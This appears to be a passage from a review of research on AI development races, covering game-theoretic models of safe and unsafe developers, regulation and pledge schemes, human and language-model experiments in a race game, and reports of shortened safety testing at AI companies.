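The next models used networks of 1,000 developers with an average of four links each. Most developers had few links, and a handful, called hubs, had a great many. Unsafe work became much rarer in the dilemma zone, except where the risk was low. The reduction was larger when a developer's neighbours also tended to be linked to each other.

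Hubs help safe behaviour spread because developers compare total earnings. A safe hub with 40 neighbours, each with four links, earns 250 even if only five of those neighbours are safe. An unsafe neighbour earns at most 240, even if all four of its rivals are safe. The neighbours therefore tend to copy the hub, and its earnings climb towards 2,000 as they become safe too. An unsafe hub can start with as much as 2,400, but its earnings fall to 1,200 once its neighbours copy it. When a safe hub and an unsafe one compare earnings, the safe one has usually earned more.

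This result depends on adding up each developer's payoffs across all its races. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of links, the benefit of hubs almost disappeared. In the example, a safe hub with safe neighbours averages 50 per race, while an unsafe developer among safe ones averages 60. The model therefore suits companies that imitate whoever makes the most money overall, but not those that look at the return on each project. It also gives a hub a separate prize in each of its 40 races, so it poorly describes a few laboratories racing to build the same AGI.

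The researchers also made some developers permanently safe, starting with the hubs, the developers with the most links. In short races in the dilemma zone, safety rose sharply as they converted the hubs, then levelled off as they moved on to less connected developers. Converting only a tenth of the hubs did not solve the problem, even when they raised those hubs' payoffs enough that any neighbour would want to copy them.

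In long races, converting the single largest hub, or 0.1 percent of the developers, was usually enough to make everyone safe. In the case tested, with a 30 percent setback risk and a 60 percent chance of detection, a safe developer earns 1 per round against a safe rival and about 2 against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer earns less than 1 against either, so safe work is already the better choice. Even so, an unsafe hub with 40 unsafe neighbours earns about 36 in total, far more than any neighbour with four links, so the neighbours copy it. If the hub becomes safe, it earns about 82, and the neighbours copy that instead.

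The same conversion also worked when the setback risk was only 10 percent, even though the developers would have earned slightly more if all had been unsafe. A regulator that starts with the largest companies could therefore have a large effect with little effort, whether or not the developers benefit. The model also keeps every link fixed, so a safe hub keeps its 40 markets even if it loses race after race, while a real company might lose them.

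### Slowing unsafe rivals or helping safe ones

Han and colleagues gave safe developers two ways to change a rival's speed. A punisher slows a rival that has been unsafe, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. A rewarder speeds up a safe rival by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action also slows the developer that takes it.

Suppose a penalty takes the same amount of speed, δ, from the punisher and its target. If the race has many rounds, punishers are risk-dominant over unsafe developers when approximately:

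p_r > 1 − 1/(3s − 2δ)

The upper limit of the dilemma zone is 78 percent with no penalty and 60 percent when δ is 1. In the second case, the punisher gives up all its speed and is certain to lose, but the unsafe winner needs 198 rounds instead of 67, so its average gain per round falls from 60 to about 20. Even a penalty that hurts both sides equally can therefore make unsafe work less attractive.

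The penalty's effect depends on counting payoffs per round. If companies instead compared what they earned from each race, a penalty that only delayed the unsafe developer would have no effect, because a developer that wins late still gets the whole prize. The penalty would have to let the safe developer win or stop the unsafe one from finishing.

Penalties that slow the rival much more than the punisher let the safe developer win, but they can lower average earnings when the risk of a setback is low. Suppose punishing slows a developer by 0.3 and its rival by 1. The punisher then moves at 0.7 and the unsafe developer at 0.5, so the punisher wins after about 142 rounds and earns about 70 per round. If the setback risk is only 10 percent, two unsafe developers would earn 67.5 each and two safe ones 50. Punishers still spread, and average earnings fall. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.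 The term refers to the developers' earnings, so it would be misleading if unsafe work also harmed the public.

Rewards follow a different rule. If a reward adds g to a rival's speed and costs the giver h, rewarders are risk-dominant over unsafe developers when:

p_r > 1 − (1 + g − h)/(3s)

A reward therefore helps only if it adds more speed to the recipient than it takes from the giver, while a penalty can help even if it slows both developers equally. In one example, a reward adds 3 to the recipient's speed and takes 1.5 from the giver's, which lowers the limit from 78 to 44 percent. But two developers that reward each other this way move at a speed of 2.5, faster than the 1.5 they could reach by cutting corners, and few exchanges of staff or knowledge are likely to be so productive. With a reward that adds 1 and takes 0.5, the limit is 67 percent.

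Rewarders also have trouble surviving. They can displace unsafe developers, but a safe developer that accepts help without giving any is faster than its helper and wins the whole prize, so these free riders then displace the rewarders. In low-risk races, unsafe developers displace the free riders in turn. This is partly why rewards didn't over-regulate by suppressing profitable risk-taking in the simulations.

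In most of the dilemma zone, penalties reduced unsafe work at least as much as rewards did. Han and colleagues suggest using rewards when nobody knows how risky a technology is, and strong penalties when the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft or medical products.

### Pledges that developers can refuse

Regulators often don't know the risk until a technology is in wide use, and by then it is hard to change. This is known as the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in 1980. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* looks for a rule that works without this knowledge. Before a race, two developers can each offer to sign a pledge to work safely, which takes effect only if both sign. The model has five kinds of developer:

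- Some sign, keep the pledge and punish a partner that breaks it.
- Some sign and keep the pledge but leave the punishing to others.
- Some sign and then work unsafely.
- Some refuse to sign and work unsafely.
- Some refuse to sign but work safely anyway.

Developers can be penalised with a loss of speed only if they sign an agreement to work safely and then work unsafely. Those that openly refuse to sign can take risks without penalty, but they can't exploit honest signers, who also work unsafely when there is no agreement.

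With a 60 percent setback risk, two honest signers get 50 each, while any pair in which one refuses gets 30 each, so signing is better. With a 10 percent risk, the signers still get 50 each, but a pair without an agreement gets 67.5 each, so refusing is better. If signing doesn't reduce their payoffs, the two choices are equal at a risk of 33 percent, which is also where developers as a group start to do better by being safe. Developers therefore sign when safety is better for the group and refuse when it isn't, without a regulator having to estimate the risk for them.

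If signing has a cost, some useful agreements will fail. At a risk of 35 percent, a pledge is worth 1.25 per round to each signer, so paperwork or inspections that cost more than that would deter both from signing. When the risk is very high, developers work safely without a pledge, so they don't sign one.

Pledges are vulnerable to developers that sign and then cheat. At a 60 percent risk, an unpunished cheat would get 60 against an honest partner, more than it could get by keeping its word. With the penalty described above, which harms the punisher little and the cheat a lot, the cheat loses the race and gets nothing. When punishment was less efficient, some cheats survived in the simulations. Results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing, which spares the honest partner the harm of doing it.

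*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) compares a pledge system with one that punishes all unsafe work. Both reduced unsafe work in the dilemma zone, but only the pledge system did so without hindering low-risk innovation.

The result depends most on developers bearing the full danger of their own work. If the harm would fall mainly on other people, two companies have no reason to sign a pledge, and in the model they would be free to refuse. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, make the same point and conclude that pledges can't replace government targets when outsiders are at risk. Developers must also be able to find out whether a partner is keeping its pledge. This was possible with the vaccine makers' pledge of 2020, because regulators would see the trial results before any sale.

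### How to pay a private regulator

Bova and colleagues studied a proposal by Clark and Hadfield (2019) for "regulatory markets". Under the proposal, a government sets safety targets and licenses private regulators, and every AI company has to hire one. Private regulators may find better ways to test AI systems because they compete with each other, but they may also save money by checking systems less carefully.

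In the model, each regulator decides whether to invest in good tests, and the companies see its choice before deciding how safely to work. A careful regulator pays 1 unit more than a careless one and catches 60 percent of unsafe companies, while a careless one catches none. The government can't directly see which regulators are careful, so it has to base its payments on outcomes.

One option is a bounty for each unsafe company that a regulator catches. Another, which the paper calls a "vigilant incentive", is to pay the regulator unless the government finds that it missed unsafe work. With a payment of 1.2, a regulator's profit is:

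| Payment scheme | Regulator | Companies are always safe | Companies are always unsafe | Companies are safe only under a careful regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty | Careful | −1 | −0.28 | −1 |
| Bounty | Careless | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vigilant | Careful | 0.2 | −0.57 | 0.2 |
| Vigilant | Careless | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

In the simulations, paying regulators a bounty for catching unsafe companies had almost no effect on safety. A bounty of 1.2 is too small to cover the cost of good tests, but a larger one would have the same basic flaw. Once companies see that a regulator is careful, they behave safely, and the regulator has no bounties to collect. It then stops investing in good tests, and the companies go back to cutting corners.

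Under the vigilant scheme, a careful regulator earns more than a careless one in the last column, where the regulator's choice determines how the companies behave. This requires a payment greater than the extra cost of good tests divided by 1 − q², where q is a careless regulator's chance of catching an unsafe company. Here q is 0, so any payment above 1 is enough. But if companies are safe anyway, a careless regulator makes more money, so regulators can become complacent and let unsafe work return.

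A detection rate of about 60 percent came closest to making companies safe only when they would jointly earn more that way, so catching every unsafe company does not maximize the model's measure of welfare. A government agency with the same detection rate removed the dilemma zone completely, but it also slowed down companies whose risks were beneficial by that measure. Private regulators slowed these companies less, because they stop investing when even good tests can't deter companies.

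This could be dangerous, although Bova and colleagues see it as a safeguard. Companies may be hard to deter because the prize is enormous, even if their work puts many people at risk. Private regulators would then give up just when the public needed them. Bova and colleagues find that over-regulation matters much less if the harm to outsiders is large, for example a fifth of the benefit from getting the technology sooner. Governments can then justify higher payments and stricter tests.

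The scheme depends on the government discovering what a regulator missed, so the government still needs its own experts. The model also leaves out collusion. If companies can choose their regulator, they may pay more to one that scrutinizes them less.

### Users who check before they trust

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which users can put pressure on regulators. Users, developers and regulators form separate populations, and individuals copy more successful members of their own population. Regulators receive funding of 4 whenever a user adopts an AI system, and enforcing the rules costs them 0.5.

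In the basic version, users can't tell good regulators from bad ones, so enforcement costs regulators money and brings none in. They eventually stop enforcing, however severe the penalties for developers. If unsafe AI harms users, users also stop adopting it. As with a bounty, rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers can produce a cycle in which enforcement lapses once developers behave.

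The outcome changes if users adopt AI only when the regulator has a good reputation, because a regulator that doesn't enforce the rules then gets no funding. If developers are safe, the regulator gains from enforcing the rules when the share of such users, multiplied by 4, exceeds the enforcement cost of 0.5, so just over one user in eight is enough. But if enforcement costs 5, the regulator doesn't gain from it even when every user is willing to adopt. Alalawi and colleagues therefore recommend that governments help pay for expensive tests of advanced AI systems and publish which regulators do them well.

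In this version, checking the regulator's reputation costs nothing, and every user either checks it or never adopts AI. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) relaxes both assumptions. Its users deal with the same developer ten times, and checking whether the developer's product is safe has a cost. Some users always check, some check less often once the developer has earned their trust, and others adopt without checking.

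Suppose a developer earns 4 from each use, safety costs it 0.5, and the penalty for an unsafe product is 0.1. A safe developer earns 3.5 per round from every adopter. An unsafe one earns 3.9 per round from a user who never checks, but averages only 0.39 from one who checks, because that user leaves after the first round. If everyone adopts at first, being unsafe is more profitable only when more than about 89 percent of users never check, so a small group of careful users can protect everyone else.

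Each user would rather leave the checking to others. In the simulations, developers became safe when the cost of checking was low. When a check cost 0.5, an eighth of what a safe product was worth to the user, developers alternated between safe and unsafe work. When it cost 1, users stopped checking, then developers became unsafe, and finally users abandoned the product. A penalty larger than the cost of safety gives developers a higher payoff for safe work than for unsafe work even when nobody checks, as long as people adopt the product.

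A check in this model always reveals the truth. That assumption might be reasonable for a chatbot that gives wrong answers, but users can't easily check whether a system will help someone build a weapon, or whether it will fail in some rare situation.

Journalists can do some of the checking. In May 2024, Google's AI search feature suggested adding glue to pizza sauce, and the company improved it after widespread ridicule. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models users who can pay for reports from a good news outlet, follow a free one that guesses at random, or decide without either.

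A developer gains from being safe if the following condition holds:

share of users who follow the good outlet × (2 × accuracy − 1) × income per user > cost of safety

In the main case, the outlet is right 90 percent of the time, a developer earns 0.4 per user and safety costs 0.1, so about 31 percent of users have to follow the outlet before safety is more profitable for developers. If the outlet is right less than 62.5 percent of the time, safety is less profitable even if every user follows it. Users lose interest in the news when most products are safe, so developers can again alternate between safe and unsafe work.

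Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried over a million starting mixtures of users and developers. In 38.6 percent of them, every developer ended up unsafe and every user stopped adopting AI. This percentage is not the probability of such a collapse in practice, since nobody knows which mixtures are realistic. In a second version, with a limited population, users and developers sometimes tried other strategies at random and could also recover from the collapse.

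In these three models, a developer's income doesn't depend on being faster than others, so the models can show how users and regulators make safety worthwhile, but not whether that pressure would be enough in a race. One open question listed in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) is when users' trust and adoption decisions speed up or slow down risky AI races.

### Scientists who race to publish

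Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021) used similar methods to simulate scientific publishing. Each scientist has a usual sample size, or number of observations per study. Larger samples give more reliable results but take longer to collect. Scientists are rewarded more for a result if nobody has already published on the same question, and the sample sizes used by the most rewarded scientists become more common.

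When the simulation rewarded scientists for publishing first, they evolved to use smaller samples and their results became less reliable. Scientists who used large samples published less often or came second, so the decline didn't require anyone to choose bad methods deliberately.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a study takes 100 days to set up and one day to test each participant. A study with 50 participants has a 30 percent chance of detecting a real effect, and one with 200 has an 80 percent chance. Each detected effect earns one unit of credit. A rival, if there is one, has a 0.5 percent chance each day of publishing first.

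| Credit per 1,000 days of work | 50 participants | 200 participants |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Rival, and second place earns nothing | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Rival, and second place earns half credit | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| No rival, and studies that find nothing also earn full credit | 6.7 | 3.3 |

The larger study is better for a scientist with no rival, but the smaller one is better for a scientist facing a rival if second place earns nothing. If second place earns half credit, the larger study is slightly better again. Giving more credit for second place, which journals call scoop protection, also reduced the harm from competition in the simulation.

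Longer set-up times also helped, because when any study takes a long time to set up, a scientist saves a smaller fraction of the total time by testing fewer people. In the example without a rival, cutting the set-up time from 100 days to 10 would make the smaller study the better choice. Tiokhin and colleagues therefore warn that reforms meant to make science more efficient, such as faster decisions by journals, could encourage worse research. Requiring scientists to register a detailed plan before they start might have the opposite effect.

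Large rewards for negative results, those that find no effect, made samples smaller. Many reformers want journals to publish such results, because otherwise the published record makes effects look more common than they are. But if a study earns the same credit whatever it finds, a scientist has less reason to make it large enough to detect an effect. The last row of the table shows an extreme case.

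The simulation's most important assumption is that researchers save time mainly by using smaller samples. The structural biologists in Hill and Stein's survey seemed to have other ways to hurry. Second place also already earns well over half credit in their field. Scientists overestimate how much they lose by being scooped, so journals may have to publicise scoop protection as well as offer it.

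## Experiments in which people and language models run the race

Researchers who model AI races assume that developers either work out their best choice or copy whoever earns more. Experiments can test whether people take less care in order to go faster when they compete. The stakes are small and the games are simple, but experimenters can decide who faces a rival and who doesn't, which nobody can do with aircraft makers or AI companies.

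### A guessing game with and without a rival

In *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, Tiokhin and Derex (2019) gave 260 students at Arizona State University a game that resembles research. In each round, students saw a grid of 25 black tiles, each hiding yellow or blue, and guessed which colour was more common. They could uncover one tile per second. A correct guess earned 15 cents and a wrong one cost 15 cents. If the first seven tiles are six yellow and one blue, yellow is the right answer about 88 percent of the time, so a student has to decide whether uncovering more tiles is worth the time.

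Some students played alone for 20 minutes and solved as many grids as they could. Others worked through the grids that an earlier student had solved alone. If the earlier student had guessed a grid correctly in less time, the later student earned nothing for a correct answer and lost nothing for a wrong one.

Under these rules, an answer is worth much less if it comes second. Against a rival who is right 80 percent of the time, a second answer that is certain to be right is worth a fifth of a point on average, because it counts only when the rival is wrong. A first answer with a 60 percent chance of being right is worth the same.

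Students with a rival uncovered 3.7 fewer tiles per grid and were right 7 percentage points less often, with a plausible range of 3 to 11 points. The study was a registered report, meaning the journal accepted the plan before the researchers collected the data, so they couldn't choose an analysis to suit the results.

Half of the students also had to solve an arithmetic problem before each tile, so they could beat a rival by solving the problems faster, without giving up any information. Students with a rival took about as long over each problem as those without one, but this result was inconclusive by the researchers' preset standard, and other experiments have found that competition makes people do arithmetic faster. Students with a rival again uncovered fewer tiles, and their accuracy again fell by 7 points. Tiokhin and Derex suggest that these students may have uncovered fewer tiles because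 that was easier than doing the arithmetic faster. The structural biologists in Hill and Stein's survey, by contrast, planned to cut their time much more than their checks.

The experiment compared students who had a rival with students who didn't, so it gives direct evidence that competition can make people hurry at the expense of accuracy. Assignment was not strictly random, because a student faced a rival whenever an unused recording was available, but this seems unlikely to explain much of the difference. Students without a rival could also earn more by solving more grids before time ran out, so the effect is what a rival added to existing time pressure.

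Players might rush even more against a live rival than against a recorded one, which can't react. Two live players could each guess earlier because they expect the other to. But a wrong guess in this game harms only the player who makes it, so the experiment can't show how careful people would be if their mistakes hurt others.

### The AI race game with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han turned the evolutionary model's race between Safe and Unsafe developers into an online game for pairs of people. Each player represented a company in a technological race, and in every round both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward 1 step and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. The race had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasted nine rounds on average and nobody knew which would be the last. The company ahead at the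 end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

Players also earned a few points in each round: 2.4 for being Unsafe against a Safe rival, 2 if both were Unsafe, 1 if both were Safe, and 0.6 for being Safe against an Unsafe rival. At the end, the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had been Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. In the 60 percent group, a winner who had been Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 percent risk. Tied players each faced their own risk, and losers faced none.

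The paper's formulas give these expected earnings for players who make the same choice in every round:

| Player's choice, rival's choice | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe, Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe, Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe, Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

When the maximum risk of a setback is 10 percent, there is no real dilemma, since two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones. At 60 and 90 percent, two Safe players do much better than two Unsafe ones. But players could mix their choices, and even the smallest lead won the whole prize. In a nine-round race against a rival who is always Safe, a player who is Unsafe just once finishes half a step ahead. Even in the 90 percent group, that player's risk of a setback is only 10 percent, and the expected gain is 99 points instead of 59. A player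 who wanted to be Safe throughout therefore had to trust the rival never to choose Unsafe.

The researchers recruited 471 people and based their main analysis on 338. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test of the rules. The two main predictions, registered in advance, were that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that people's appetite for risk would be related to how often they chose Unsafe. The researchers measured this appetite by having each person choose one of six gambles.

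Neither prediction held. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 55.8 percent of the time in the 60 percent group and 56.4 percent in the 90 percent group. The actual risks were closer together than 60 and 90 percent, because a winner who chose Unsafe in 56 percent of rounds faced a 34 percent risk in the first group and a 50 percent risk in the second. Still, this large increase in risk seems to have had little or no effect on how people played.

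After seeing these results, the researchers added the group with a maximum of 10 percent, whose members chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. In a simple comparison that treated the two players in a pair as independent, this rate was significantly higher than in either of the other groups. But paired players responded to each other, and the differences were no longer significant in an analysis that accounted for this and for players' backgrounds. The groups also played on different dates and differed in composition. About 69 percent of players in the 10 percent group came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. These differences make it hard to say how much the lower risk mattered.

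### Does falling behind make people less careful?

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* takes its title from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after their predictions had failed. Such analyses can reveal useful patterns, but they are also more likely to find patterns that are due to chance. The researchers looked at whether a player's choice was linked to the rival's last move, the player's position in the race and the player's first choice.

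The rival's last move had the clearest link to a player's next choice. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were higher after the rival played Unsafe than after the rival played Safe, by a factor of about 1.8 if the player had just played Safe and 2.7 if the player had just played Unsafe. Multiplying the odds by 1.8 would raise a 50 percent chance to about 65 percent. In the preregistered statistical model, which gives each pair its own baseline, the factors fall to about 1.3 and 1.8. Some of the link may therefore exist because certain pairs played Unsafe often throughout, not because one player was responding to the other.

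Players who began with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later, but this link was not statistically significant in the fullest analyses.

The evidence on players' position in the race is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The researchers ran two full versions of their main analysis. In the version that accounted for players' first choices, players who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe (p = 0.048, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05). The p-value was 0.113 in the other version and 0.064 in the preregistered model.

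Even the significant result applies only when both players had just been Safe. Adding up the published coefficients from that version gives the effect of position in the other situations:

| Previous round | Odds of choosing Unsafe for each step further ahead |
|---|---|
| Both players Safe | 26% lower |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | 8% lower |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | 19% higher |
| Both players Unsafe | 23% higher |

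Players chose Unsafe 58 percent of the time overall, so in most rounds at least one of the two players chose it. In simpler versions of the analysis, which estimate a single effect for all four situations, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Falling behind may still lead people to take more risks. Players who prefer Unsafe move faster and so tend to be ahead, which could hide this effect. Researchers could separate the effect of falling behind from players' preferences by starting some randomly chosen players a step or two behind.

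The setback rules also make it hard to tell why a player who is far behind chooses Unsafe. Losers face no setback, so a player who expects to lose can choose Unsafe without risking one and earn 1.4 more points per round. Such a player might be afraid of losing or gambling on a comeback, but might also just be collecting the extra points.

In the 90 percent group, a player could do better by losing. Suppose one player always chooses Unsafe, while the other starts with Safe and then copies the rival. After nine rounds, the second player is half a step behind and keeps 16.6 points. The winner has a 90 percent chance of losing everything, so their expected score is only 11.8. Most real dangers are very different, since a company that is losing an AI race can still release a harmful system.

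Fernández Domingos and Han recommend policies that reduce competitive pressure, but their experiment can't show what such policies would do, since every player had a rival and the prize never changed. A better test would have some people play alone for the same average reward, or vary the second-place player's share of the prize.

It's also unclear how much these players can tell us about companies. They spent about 20 minutes on the experiment and could earn a bonus of at most £5. An AI company also has lawyers, customers and employees who may object to an unsafe decision. The small stakes may help explain why a maximum risk of 90 percent didn't frighten people more than one of 60 percent.

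### Language models in the same race

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can also play the game if a program describes the state of the race each round and prompts them for a choice. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had each of seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play against copies of itself. The team, which included Fernández Domingos and Han, compared the results with the data from their human players.

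Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The rate was 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 percent for its Claude Opus 5.

The models also responded differently to risk. The table gives rates over whole races for the five models with published figures, and from the second round on for people:

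| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Gemini models chose Safe more often as the risk rose, as the researchers had expected people to do. Claude Opus 5 changed most sharply, choosing Unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. GPT-5-nano mostly chose Safe even at 10 percent risk, where two players who always choose Unsafe earn slightly more than two who always choose Safe. Each figure for a model comes from only ten races, so small differences between the figures mean little.

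GPT-5.4-nano's overall rate of 54 percent was close to the human rate of 56 percent, but people's choices followed the rival's last move much more than the model's did. The researchers sorted the first five rounds of every race into eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three patterns and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two.

People could be expected to be more diverse, because the human data came from 340 different people, while each model's data came from one system playing 60 times. A single person who played 60 times would probably also show less variety. It would be fairer to compare the human sample with a large mixture of models with different instructions.

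People were also hard to predict. Pham and colleagues tried to forecast each human choice from both players' last moves, the gap between the players, the maximum risk and the round number. The forecasts scored 54 percent on a measure where guessing scores 50. The exploratory findings about human players are therefore of little use for predicting what a particular person will do next. Even the rival's last move, the most useful of the five facts, helps only slightly.

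### Do the models understand the game?

A language model can give a valid answer in every round without keeping track of the race. Pham and colleagues tested this with 685 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time and always gave the correct payoff for a single round. But it worked out the current state of the race correctly only 37 percent of the time, updated that state correctly after a move 22 percent of the time, and calculated an expected payoff correctly 17 percent of the time.

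Qwen wasn't one of the seven models in the comparison, and the researchers didn't report the same test for those seven. More capable models may well handle the game's rules much better, but without the test nobody can tell whether GPT-5-nano plays Safe because of the risk or because the word "safe" sounds like the right answer.

Other results suggest that wording matters a great deal. The researchers told Qwen eight stories about the same game and replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. Some stories changed how it played, by up to 34 percentage points, when P stood for Safe, but the story made no difference when Q did. A player who understood the game would have no reason to care which letter stood for which choice. In another test, the researchers added a card with correct calculations of each choice's immediate payoff, progress and risk. The rate of Unsafe choices rose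 from 52 to 61 percent, although the margins of error overlap and average earnings hardly changed.

Instructions had an even larger effect. The researchers told each model how willing the executive running its company was to take risks, using a six-step scale. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, the appetite for risk shown in the gambles had almost no connection with how they played. The two results don't measure the same thing, because the description in the prompt is as much an instruction as a personality trait. If a company lets AI agents make decisions about development, its instructions may matter more than which model it uses.

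### Races with three to five players

The evolutionary model predicts more unsafe work as developers join a short race. Pham and colleagues tried races with three, four and five players, using only the two OpenAI models:

| Model | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily less safe as the group grew. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe much more often in these larger races than in its two-player races, but the researchers did not run a matching two-player version. Adding players also changed the payoffs and made the prompt longer, so these races can't isolate the effect of having more rivals.

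The language model results show why it is hard to interpret the effect of a player's position. When the prompt did not describe GPT-5-nano's executive, the model chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time while leading or tied for the lead and 33 percent while in last place, a pattern that fear of falling behind would produce. When the prompt described a bold executive, the order reversed, to 63 percent in the lead and 50 percent in last place. The researchers think this is probably because players that often choose Unsafe get into the lead, a problem that also affects the human data. For GPT-5.4-nano, position made almost no difference.

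### Simulated regulators and users

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had language models play an AI developer, a regulator and a user. They took the payoffs from the model of Alalawi and colleagues. In each game, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Mistral Large played all three roles.

The two models gave opposite results on whether it helps if users adopt AI only when the regulator has a good reputation. In single-round games, this condition led GPT-4o towards trust, enforcement and safe development. With Mistral Large, it led the user to refuse AI, the regulator not to enforce the rules and the developer to act unsafely, even when enforcement was cheap.

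Both results are consistent with the payoffs. Suppose the user requires a good reputation and enforcement lowers the regulator's payoff only slightly. If everyone cooperates, the user gets 4, and the developer and the regulator get 3.5 each. A developer that alone stopped cooperating would get 2.5, and a user or regulator that did so would get 0, so none of them gains by changing alone. If instead the user refuses AI, the developer is unsafe and the regulator does nothing, then all three get 0, and again none of them can gain by changing alone. The game therefore has at least two equilibria, and the payoffs don't determine which one the players will reach.

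Repeating the game for ten rounds changed the results again. GPT-4o's developers and regulators began cooperatively and became less so, while Mistral Large's cooperation dipped and then recovered. Buscemi and colleagues hypothesise that the models' training data, including news about AI companies and regulators, may explain some of this behaviour. They also acknowledge that the choice of model strongly affects the results. For example, the results from GPT-4o and Mistral Large support opposite conclusions about whether a government should publish regulators' reputations.

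Each game in the study also has only one developer, so there is no race. The results can suggest how AI systems might behave if companies or regulators used them as advisers, but not whether rivalry makes developers less safe.

Simulated players are cheap, so researchers can use them to find confusing instructions or unintended loopholes before paying human participants. But they are a poor replacement for people, because a language model doesn't lose money after a setback and its training data may include descriptions of similar games. Any quirk of a model will also appear in every run, so a thousand runs of the same model are not equivalent to a thousand participants.

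### Role-playing the end of the race

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which teams usually represent the US and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn, the teams choose policies and divide their research effort, sometimes in secret, as they approach "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three facilitators saw in 43 games between 2020 and 2024.

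The companies in these games often told governments that safety was important while neglecting it themselves. Many put off safety research until they were close to the most advanced AI, then hurried to finish it or tried to get others to pay for it. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team that was about to deploy such a system the chance to wait. No team delayed because of safety concerns, even though in at least ten games more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance.

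The team in second place sometimes attacked the leader, by hacking or military force, to stop it from deploying its system. Formal models of races usually omit such attacks, so a follower can only speed up, take risks or give up. In a few games, players agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, but at least one of them usually broke the agreement in secret.

These observations are a good source of hypotheses, but they are much weaker evidence than an experiment. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided what happened when players tried something the rules didn't cover, and wrote the paper. They also compared notes over the years, so their impressions are not independent. They had filled in report forms for only 17 of the 43 games and had to rely more on memory for the rest, and people tend to remember a dramatic betrayal better than a game in which everyone kept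 their word.

The design also makes some of the findings likely. The facilitators built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and they made technology advance faster than they expected it to in reality. Their finding that governments reacted too slowly therefore partly reflects their own rules. The same applies to their view that pausing often led to better outcomes, because the facilitators decided how safe each system was, partly by rolling dice.

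The players were also unusual in that many came from communities interested in AI risk, and they may have imitated the reckless companies they had read about. They had little reason to wait, because a team that holds back near the end of a game may miss its only chance to win, and the players don't have to live with the consequences.

Researchers could test the most important of these hypotheses by changing one part of the game at a time. They could randomly give some companies a competitor and others none, with the same budget and number of turns, to find out whether rivalry makes teams postpone safety work. Hiding the number of turns would show how much of the last-minute rush comes from knowing the game is about to end. People who had no part in designing the game could judge the teams' safety work without knowing which teams had faced a rival.

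## What AI companies do under competition

Researchers cannot run an experiment that gives one AI company a rival and another none, so the evidence here comes from the companies' published safety policies, what employees have told reporters, and what chief executives have publicly said they would do if everyone else slowed down. By the end of 2026, there was enough of this material to compare with the models of innovation races.

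### Shorter tests and late documents

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to check its newest models for dangers, down from months in the past. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months, and one of them told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

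Both accounts could be right. An automated test may do in an afternoon what used to take a team a week, so a company may be able to run as many checks in less time. But automation mostly speeds up tests that people have already thought of, and testers may find a danger in the second month that nobody was looking for.

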